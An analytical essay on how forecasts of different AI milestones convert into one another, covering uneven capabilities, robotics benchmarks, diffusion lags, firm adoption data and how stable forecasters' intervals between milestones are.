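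Greenblatt attributes the gap to what an AI can do when its work is easy to check. The AI writes tests, tries a solution, sees what fails and tries again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. AI companies can also train models more easily on tasks with an automatic score. He thinks that on these tasks each doubling of the horizon is now easier than the last. If so, the trend on these tasks is moving further ahead of the others, and the gap will not stay at 20.

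Greenblatt also ran trials in which the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two very large software projects, each of which might take a person 3 to 30 years. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on a hard AI research task, which was also easy to check but involved improving something people had already optimised well. It was not very good at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. Greenblatt did not disclose the tasks, and the estimates are his alone, but only a large error could explain the difference between a week and several months.

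A forecaster who had used a factor of 4 to convert between the two kinds of software task would have been off by a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings. Greenblatt gives a rate of one doubling every 3.5 months for METR's suite in 2025, which makes the error about eight months. If the true factor is 100, the error is about sixteen months. Like the choice of definition, such errors matter most to people with short timelines.

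Judgment may be a bigger problem. Greenblatt uses "judgment", or "taste", to mean making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward. He finds that it is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out multi-step work. He suspects that it comes mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of data, which he guesses is progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Practice in a specific domain also helps but doesn't transfer well to others. This case is close to the second row of the table, where y grows at half the speed of x. A milestone that requires AI to choose a research programme needs much more judgment than one that requires it to write code to a given specification. Greenblatt adds that pretraining might speed up in 2026, in which case the problem could shrink quickly.

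### A profile across ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures unevenness across a much wider range of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of mental testing. The abilities are grouped into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

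| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the total can only reach 100 if every domain reaches 10, and three of the ten did not improve. One of them, long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, stayed at zero, and extending its trend in a straight line keeps it there. The same table therefore supports a date of 2029 or no date, depending on whether the forecaster extends the total or the individual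 domain scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the domains in this way. In people, an extreme deficiency in one domain usually impairs general functioning, so a high score in mathematics shouldn't make up for having no memory. The alternative is an average that penalises weak domains more heavily, such as the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), which would give GPT-5 a zero.

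The choice of average doesn't affect the date of AGI under this definition, because every average gives 100 only when a model has full marks in every domain. But it can greatly affect the date of an earlier milestone. A model with no long-term memory storage could score 90 on the simple total, but its geometric mean would be zero. A forecaster would have to know which ability was missing to convert a forecast for "90% of the way to AGI" into one for AGI.

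These scores are old for the field, because developers have released several stronger models since GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it act as an agent, but he doubted that it would reach full marks in every domain. A broader review from early 2026 by the research institute Stanford HAI still found uneven capabilities. Leading models met or exceeded human performance on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics but lagged at telling the time, learning from video and planning in multiple steps.

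The list of domains is also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses nine domains in its AI indicators, including manipulation and robotic intelligence. A system could get full marks in every row of the table above and still fall short on those two OECD scales.

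### Physical tasks

Physical work is the clearest case of a lagging ability, but the most widely quoted figure for it is misleading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The lower figure apparently comes from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, for which eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* gives a best result of 12.4%. But the BEHAVIOR competition also runs in a simulator, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains. The gap is therefore probably due to how long and varied the household tasks are, and it is weak evidence of how robots would do in an actual kitchen.

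The 2026 competition has 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and a robot fully succeeds only if it meets every goal within the time limit. Scores seem to be rising fast. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports full success in 37.4% of 500 attempts at 50 of the activities, and cites 14% for an entry in the 2025 competition. These two results don't give a reliable growth rate, because they come from different evaluation settings, and the newer one is self-reported and used 25 saved versions of the model.

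Robots still fail more often when conditions change. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot controllers in simulation. One succeeded 53.9% of the time in conditions like those it was trained in and 34.3% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Success rates were often close to zero on tasks that depend on precise contact, such as plugging in a charger or driving a screw, even when the robot completed some of the steps.

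Some evidence suggests that general ability carries over to robots. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller without training it for the benchmarks. The model was competitive with controllers trained on robot data on several benchmarks, but it had a low success rate on one and fell far behind the trained controllers on another. The researchers conclude that general reasoning helps but does not ensure reliable control of a particular robot body. Epoch AI found that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a model with broad pretraining, as developers of language systems came to do in the last decade. Progress in robotics could therefore speed up as those models improve.

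The lag affects only some conversions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, as does the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, so slow progress in robotics need not separate their dates. HLMI requires every task, so converting a date for either kind of AGI into a date for HLMI also requires a forecast of robotics, and the AGI date doesn't help with that. In an earlier talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner points out that AGI used to mean AI that could do everything a human can and has drifted towards meaning AI that can do the cognitive part. Treating an old AGI forecast and a new one as forecasts of the same event can therefore overlook all physical work.

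### How quickly a gap can close

The best reply to the objection is that weaknesses in AI often don't last. Todd wrote in 2026 that leading models couldn't even beat children at Pokémon. That July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentioned that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed.

The same post was about a more serious weakness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of them. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet the model scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the same test.

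*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra got its second score, 99.9%, with the Provider Adapter harness.

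News reports widely compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two numbers come from different tests. The like-for-like improvement, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when the testers turned its reasoning effort off. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning about unfamiliar situations was apparently trouble keeping track of earlier work, which engineers could fix without building a better model.

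This helps the one-line view in one respect, because some of the measured unevenness did not reflect a difference in underlying ability. But it also makes milestones harder to date. By September 2026, AI had reached the milestone "AI scores 95% on ARC-AGI-3" with one harness but not with the other. The choice of harness matters because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

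Even experts on a particular gap can misjudge how long it will last. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would go on needing many more moves than people to solve a new game. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had overestimated how long this ability would lag, whereas Greenblatt underestimated how far a different ability would get ahead. Such errors matter for conversion because it requires knowing how fast each ability will improve, not just that it will.

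ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Closing the gap in these games also did not close the gap in robotics.

### Gaps that shrink before the milestone

Many people expect unevenness to fade. In their view, once AI can automate AI research it can work on everything it is still bad at, and the remaining gaps will disappear. Toner says they might be right, but she gives several reasons why large gaps could last well into the transition:

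- Some results are hard to check. Whether a business strategy was any good may not become clear for years, so there is little to train on.
- Some work depends on context that nobody can paste into a prompt. A colleague of hers manages research grants through clumsy university portals with out-of-date guidance, and has to know which people to call when something doesn't work.
- Some settings have adversaries. A scientist's AI assistant faces nobody who wants it to fail, while a military system does.
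- Some work that looks cognitive relies on physical experience, such as advising a chemist on equipment that the chemist built by hand.

Any of these could be y. Suppose the optimists are right and y does catch up. In the toy model, let y grow by 0.5 a year at first and by 3 a year once the catch-up begins, while x still grows by 1. B then arrives a little under four years after A if the catch-up begins in year 7, and more than six years after A if it begins in year 10. Both gaps are shorter than the original eight years, but A arrives in year 4 either way, so we can't tell from A's date which gap will follow.

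Milestones beyond the catch-up are much easier to convert. A harder milestone than B, which needs x = 6 and y = 9, arrives one year after B whether the catch-up began in year 7 or year 10. Shrinking unevenness can therefore make late milestones convertible into one another while leaving the early ones, which people can observe first, almost useless for predicting when the late ones will arrive.

The exception is when reaching A triggers the catch-up. If y starts growing by 3 a year as soon as A arrives in year 4, it reaches 6 before x does, and B follows A by two years, just as it would have if progress had been even. An automated AI researcher might be such a milestone. A high score on a set of puzzle games probably isn't, and neither is a long time horizon on software that is easy to check, unless that kind of software is enough to speed up the rest of AI research.

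## The objection from separate causes

Even if every AI ability improved at the same speed, some milestones would depend on more than ability. Transformative AI requires a change in society, which depends on what companies buy, what regulators allow and how fast factories can build machines. These factors have their own causes, so a forecaster who knew exactly when AI would reach a given level of ability might still not know when society would change.

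The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay on AI Snake Oil. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as mass unemployment or rapid growth. But a definition has to describe the AI system itself, or nobody could tell on the day of release whether a system met it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the link between a system's properties and its impacts "tenuous", because it depends greatly on the environment where people use the system. A system's properties at release therefore don't settle whether it will transform society.

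They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb's use helped end the war quickly. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world, although it looks like a test of a system. For example, AI can't fully do a medical researcher's job unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do, however capable the AI is. They find that the definition of "powerful AI" from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, combines what the AI can do, such as proving unsolved theorems, with what people let it do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A forecast of powerful AI is therefore partly a forecast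 of what people will let AI do.

This argument shows that capability alone doesn't determine impact, but the delay between them could still be predictable. If every major technology took thirty years to spread, a forecaster could add thirty years to a date for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity, computing and the internet did. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before it raised manufacturing productivity. They warn against assuming the same gap for AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but such rapid adoption doesn't show that productivity gains will come quickly too.

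### Transformation without AGI

Many narrower systems could together meet the definition of transformative AI, because it doesn't mention generality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to feel transformative effects long before AI is humanlike in every respect. They think these effects will come from "millions of boring little business process adaptations".

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, describes a physical version of this route. He expects specialised machines to stay cheaper than humanoid robots for most tasks. A robot bolted to a factory floor does nearly all the work, and a person brings it parts or repairs it. Companies automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand production. If human time were the only limit on production, the same workforce could produce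 20 times as much at 95% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. No machine in such an economy would need to be able to do a whole job.

Gains that large in one industry would not automatically spread to the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the weakest sector to limit long-term growth, so a twentyfold gain in manufacturing might do little for an economy short of housing or medical care. The narrow route therefore probably requires systems for many industries, though no single system would have to work in all of them.

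If either route can lead to transformation, the date is

T_effect = the earlier of (T_narrow + L_narrow) and (T_AGI + L_AGI)

where T is when the necessary systems exist and L is how long they take to transform society. Suppose that good enough narrow systems exist in 2035 and need ten years to spread, while AGI would need fifteen. Transformation then comes in 2045 if AGI arrives in 2031, in 2060 or never. A forecaster who moved the AGI date by a decade would have no reason to move the date of transformation, unless the new AGI date was before 2030.

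### AGI without transformation

AGI might also arrive and change little for a long time. Before AI can raise output, companies have to turn it into usable products, train their staff and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to move to tasks that AI doesn't yet do, so AI that outperforms humans at most of today's valuable work wouldn't necessarily cause sudden mass unemployment.

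Regulation could restrict the use of AGI even if customers wanted it. The medical researcher is an extreme case, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar obstacles in nearly every job. The developer might also keep the system to itself. Sarma and colleagues mention legal, regulatory and strategic reasons why a company's AGI could remain unavailable to most people for some time.

Physical capital is a separate constraint. An AI that met a purely cognitive definition of AGI could design a factory but would still need machines or people to build it. Lee uses the example of Starship, whose delivery robots drive along pavements. Six years before the debate, he saw them working well and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability, human labour and thin profit margins slowed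 it down, rather than the lack of a technical breakthrough. This is a single case, and AGI would probably attract far more investment than a lunch-delivery robot, but it shows that a working machine can spread much more slowly than an informed observer expects.

Even the beginning of a transformation may be hard to date. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, and that it was extraordinary because it continued for decades. An equally large change due to AI might therefore not stand out in any particular year. Defining transformation as a tenfold acceleration of growth gives forecasters a clearer target, but a society could go through another industrial revolution without meeting it.

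### AI research or ordinary work first

People also disagree about whether AI will automate AI research before or after it automates most ordinary work. The AI Futures Project's model and Cotra's six milestones both start with the automation of AI research. AI companies can automate their own work without waiting for customers, and Cotra says they are already trying to automate it as fast as they can.

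There is also more money in automating software engineering than writing, and AI is easier to train on software because writing is harder to score. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. It gives AI a 50% chance of being able to rebuild the web interface for a complex economic model by late 2027. For moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which is two hours of tedious work, the 50% date is later, in mid-2028.

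Fully automated AI research could also come late. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI already does a significant share of AI research, but that limited computing power, cost and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas still hold progress back. Some abilities might also require data from people and from the real world. If AI had to learn those abilities on the job, companies would have to use it widely before it could finish automating its own improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong and that AI research might speed up without limit. But they think either AGI or this kind of self-improvement could arrive while the other was still far off.

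The order matters for conversion because it changes what a forecaster can infer about the second milestone from the first. If research is automated first and this speeds up everything else, the automation of ordinary work might follow within a few years. If ordinary work is automated first, automated research cannot have caused it, and the interval from the research milestone to the ordinary-work milestone is negative.

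### From capability to output

OpenAI meant its GDPval benchmark to be closer to real work than most tests. It has 1,320 realistic tasks from many occupations, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted.

Slow adoption could explain this, but so could a benchmark that overstates what AI can do. Epoch AI favours the second explanation, because tasks that developers can score quickly and often tend to be cleaner than real ones. One of its researchers also gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. One agent built a working copy of the economic model's web interface, but the copy's predictions were badly wrong. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. A third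 copied an article onto a website and made up the footnotes. Developers have released stronger models since. But if AI could not yet do the work, the muted effects of early 2026 aren't evidence of a long delay between capability and impact.

Stronger evidence of a gap comes from software, where both the work and the product leave records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools. The first completes code as a developer types, the second works alongside the developer and the third takes a task and works alone. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because people who had apparently not adopted the tools might have been using AI privately. Activity after adopting all three generations,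 as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, was:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the difference arose because people still have to review the code and prepare the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value of zero would mean that it can't make up for any of the shortage.

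A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If X is the amount of code, H is human effort and both start at 1, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. After the first doubling, further progress in writing code therefore adds little unless something also reduces the load on the people at the next stage.

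The ratio of growth in commits to growth in releases also changed between generations of tools. With the first generation, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. A forecaster who scaled those figures proportionally would have expected a 180% rise in commits to bring a 50% rise in releases, but Demirer and colleagues found a 30% rise.

The gain was smaller still when measured by use. The researchers found more new applications across four large marketplaces, with sharp increases on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store but little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, so AI could have had larger effects there.

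### How many firms use AI

Figures for AI use in the wider economy depend heavily on what counts as using AI. The US Census Bureau originally asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did in late 2025. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording.

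The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a national AI use rate of 19.8% in early May 2026, with about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. More recent figures from the bureau's 22 October release show large differences by firm size. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six consecutive surveys and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

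Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for an AI product or service at more than half by September 2026, apparently using data from the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The milestone "half of firms use AI" could therefore already have passed or still be years away, depending on the measure.

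Use also tends to be shallow. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Few firms report large effects from AI. Tabarrok cites Census answers from November 2025 to February 2026 in which 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. The rest were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

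These results are good evidence that partial automation can have small effects. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because a human bottleneck limits output only while a human is part of the process. If AI could also review the code, prepare the release and sell the product, the 0.25 estimate would no longer be much use for predicting output. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI agents will take over whole jobs without careful testing and reorganisation. Someone who disagrees can accept every adoption figure above and still expect rapid change after AGI.

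### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population that could go on copying itself without people, avoids part of the problem because it depends on deployment as well as ability. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can handle the work. Someone who expects them to hold back has a real disagreement with her about the future that forecasts of capability alone would not show.

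She doubts that adoption within the AI industry will take more than a couple of years, because that industry is unusual. It is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and its culture favours new technology. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself.

This reply is convincing for AI laboratories and chip design, but less so for mines and power stations, which AI also needs and which AI companies mostly don't run. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, much as general language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time. Her reply also doesn't apply to schools or hospitals, which have no comparable reason to race.

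Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Yet Cotra recalled him saying that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary *cognitive* abilities within ten years. Much of the forty-year gap between their forecasts is therefore about how long it would take to get enough capable robots once AI has those abilities.

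Cotra thinks poor control is the main limit on today's humanoid robots, so better AI would make the existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years even after someone builds one with all the necessary abilities.

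Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AI will work out the rest by experiment. She adds that AI might invent tiny self-replicating machines and not need humanoid robots. If so, a forecaster could not work out the time between the milestones from even a careful estimate of how fast robot factories could grow.

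Lee accepts that a weaker milestone, AI directing people through cameras and earpieces, would come a decade or more before robots could replace those people cheaply. But he thinks such a society would need perhaps tens of millions of people, far more than the thousand or so Cotra suggested, because someone would have to be present at every mine and telephone pole where the robots get stuck.

### Predictable delays and choices

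Some of the delays in this debate are long but fairly predictable. Lee agrees that once companies start to mass-produce a good robot, forecasters can extrapolate production and costs. If annual production started at 10,000 robots and doubled every year, it would reach 100 million after a little more than 13 years. Someone with a date for the first good robot could add those years to estimate when production would reach that level, and expect an error that was small compared with the delay.

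The time needed to make a robot reliable is harder to estimate. Lee recalls that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had software that handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. A forecaster can still use a wide range for such a delay and narrow it as evidence comes in. Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would count, including the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands.

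Delays that depend on policy are different, because evidence about AI cannot show how long they will last. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, and a government then either approves its use in medicine after three years or bans it for twenty. The effect on medicine would begin in 2038 or 2055. If the two decisions are equally likely, any date between 2038 and 2055 is a median, although the effect would not begin in any of the years between.

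The delay can also differ between countries with almost the same technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that Chinese AI companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, but that China was much further behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They thought changing this would require different policies, and that AGI alone would not be enough.

Forecasters can put probabilities on political decisions too, so an outside observer could still calculate a date. But the arrival of AGI might change those decisions. A sudden arrival could frighten a government into strict rules, or persuade it to remove existing ones before a rival country got ahead. The interval would then depend on when and how AGI arrived, and past technologies give little idea whether it would be longer or shorter. A government deciding how to regulate AI also can't take the interval from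 a forecast, because its own decision will partly determine the interval.

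## Whether the intervals between milestones are stable

Several forecasters have given dates for more than one milestone. None of the later milestones has arrived, so the real intervals are still unknown. But the forecasts do show whether people who follow AI closely agree about the intervals, and whether they keep an interval the same when they change a date. If they disagree about an interval or keep revising it, a reader has no reliable number to add when converting someone else's forecast.

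### Forecasters who date several milestones

Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives his and Cotra's medians for parity in AI research and in AI production, where parity is the point at which losing the AI would slow a field more than losing the humans. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April medians for the automated coder, and reports that their medians for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier between January and April. The January medians were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026), so their April medians for that milestone were about mid-2029 and mid-2033.

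| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI, about mid-2029 | About 1 year |
| Lifland | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI, about mid-2033 | About 3 years |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 | About 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Parity in AI production and war, late 2034 | 3.5 to 4 years |

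Kokotajlo and Lifland work for the same organisation and use the same model and definitions, yet Lifland's gap between the coder and top-expert-dominating AI is about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. Adding Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's date for the coder would put top-expert-dominating AI in mid-2031, two years earlier than Lifland forecasts.

The difference between Cotra and Greenblatt is harder to interpret because their later milestones are defined slightly differently. Greenblatt's also covers everything relevant to winning wars, such as tactics and logistics, which makes it harder to reach. On the other hand, he allows a brief period for people to repurpose robots and factories once AI is good enough. These definitions may explain some of the extra year or so between his milestones. He also warns that his forecasts moved noticeably after one more week of thought, so differences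 of a few months mean little.

Greenblatt considers his forecasts close to Lifland's, but he expects the automated coder earlier than Lifland does and top-expert-dominating AI later. Greater optimism about the speed of AI progress would make both dates earlier, so it alone can't explain the difference. Greenblatt expects a longer interval between the two milestones, so shifting Lifland's dates by a fixed amount would not produce Greenblatt's.

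In a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to particular numbers in their model. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the automated coder arrives in June 2028. Kokotajlo thinks AI's time horizon currently doubles every 4 months. Replacing this with Lifland's 4.5 months moves the arrival date to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thinks the coder needs a time horizon of 1 year at an 80% success rate, whereas Lifland thinks it needs 125 years. Changing that as well moves the arrival date to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's own settings.

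In the model, those two numbers explain nearly all of their disagreement about when the coder will arrive. The time from the coder to superintelligence depends mostly on how fast AI's research taste improves, a rate that Kokotajlo sets at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens that time from 1 year to 1.75 years. They could therefore agree on when the coder will arrive and still disagree about how long superintelligence will take after that.

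### How the gaps change when forecasts do

In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to get 2031 for top-expert-dominating AI, which he also calls AGI. By January 2026, his medians were mid-2032 for an automated coder and January 2035 for AGI, two and a half years apart. Adding one year to the new coder median would have given an AGI date a year and a half earlier than his. Part of the increase comes from the change of coding milestone, because a superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an automated coder and so leaves less to do before AGI.

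His January medians also differed from the output of his own model. He put the coder about a year and a half later than the model did, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and AI companies might run short of data. But he put AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. The gap between the two milestones was therefore about five and a half years in the model, more than twice as long as in his own forecast. He couldn't have got his dates by deciding that the model was too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, because that would have moved both milestones in the same direction.

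The gaps held up much better between January and April 2026. Kokotajlo's medians for the coder and for AGI both moved about a year and a half earlier, and they stayed about a year apart. Lifland's gap was two and a half to three years in January and about three in April. (The project has given his earlier date for the coder as both early and mid-2032, so the small difference may not be real.)

This is good evidence that a conversion can work for a few months, at least within one person's forecasts. But some of the stability comes from the forecasters' model, in which an earlier coder brings every later milestone forward too. They changed their dates mainly because time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and they added much less new evidence about what happens after the coder arrives.

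By August 2026, there was more evidence about that stage. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved slightly earlier overall, but the model now accounted for the training a company has to do before it can benefit from better software, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, which by itself would make takeoff faster.

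The project now estimates the coder's date from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from the revenue of AI companies. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident about when the coder will arrive. Their agreement is no reason for more confidence about the interval after the coder arrives, because none of them estimates it.

Comparisons over long periods can also mix forecasts of different things. For example, the August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters had not been clear about this before. Some of them had already been assuming it, although the project's supplementary materials implied that they allowed for slowdowns.

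The project's graph of past AGI medians mixes targets much more. In November 2020, Kokotajlo forecast a "point of no return" in 2030. In November 2023, he forecast that AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs in 2027. Lifland's 2021 forecast of 2060 was for transformative AI. The project lists the original statement behind each point, so readers can see its target.

Larger groups of forecasters change their intervals too. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed AI forecasts from a 2022 tournament and compared them with Metaculus, where the medians in October 2022 were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. One team in the tournament noted that the date for weakly general AI had moved six years closer during the year, and that the date for general AI, which it gave as 2042, had moved 15 years closer in recent months. If both changes happened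 over roughly the same period, the gap shrank by about nine years.

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later while the median for general AI moved earlier, so the gap fell from about 5.6 years to 4.1. If forecasters got the second date by adding a fixed interval to the first, both dates would have moved in the same direction. However, the two questions can have different forecasters, and each has its own conditions that might delay it. For example, the question on weakly general AI requires a type of Turing test that developers may have little interest in running, so its forecast date could move later even while AI improves.

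### The spread within one forecast

Even a single forecaster may be very unsure of an interval at a given time. Lifland's forecasts in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post give a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after the automated coder and a 60% chance that it arrives in less than three years, which leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer. Adding two years to his automated coder date would therefore give a superintelligence date with a 30% chance of being at least a year too late and a 40% chance of being at least a year too early.

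His model gave a 26% chance that the wait would be less than a year and a 43% chance that it would be less than three. He raised the chance of a wait of one to three years the most, from 17% to 30%, because hardware research and the wider economy take time to automate. He thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

The interval is still much less uncertain than the coder's arrival date. In the same post, Lifland gave the coder a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. An error of a few years in the interval therefore matters mainly in the early half of the distribution, where the 10th percentile and the median are only five years apart.

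Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in the August update, adjusted the interval from the coder to top-expert-dominating AI by hand. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research, and he thinks that automation makes waits of more than five years quite unlikely. He therefore gave each simulation a maximum wait of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum wait of six months, in case AI research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out. These limits are reasonable guesses, but another forecaster could choose different ones and get a noticeably different interval.

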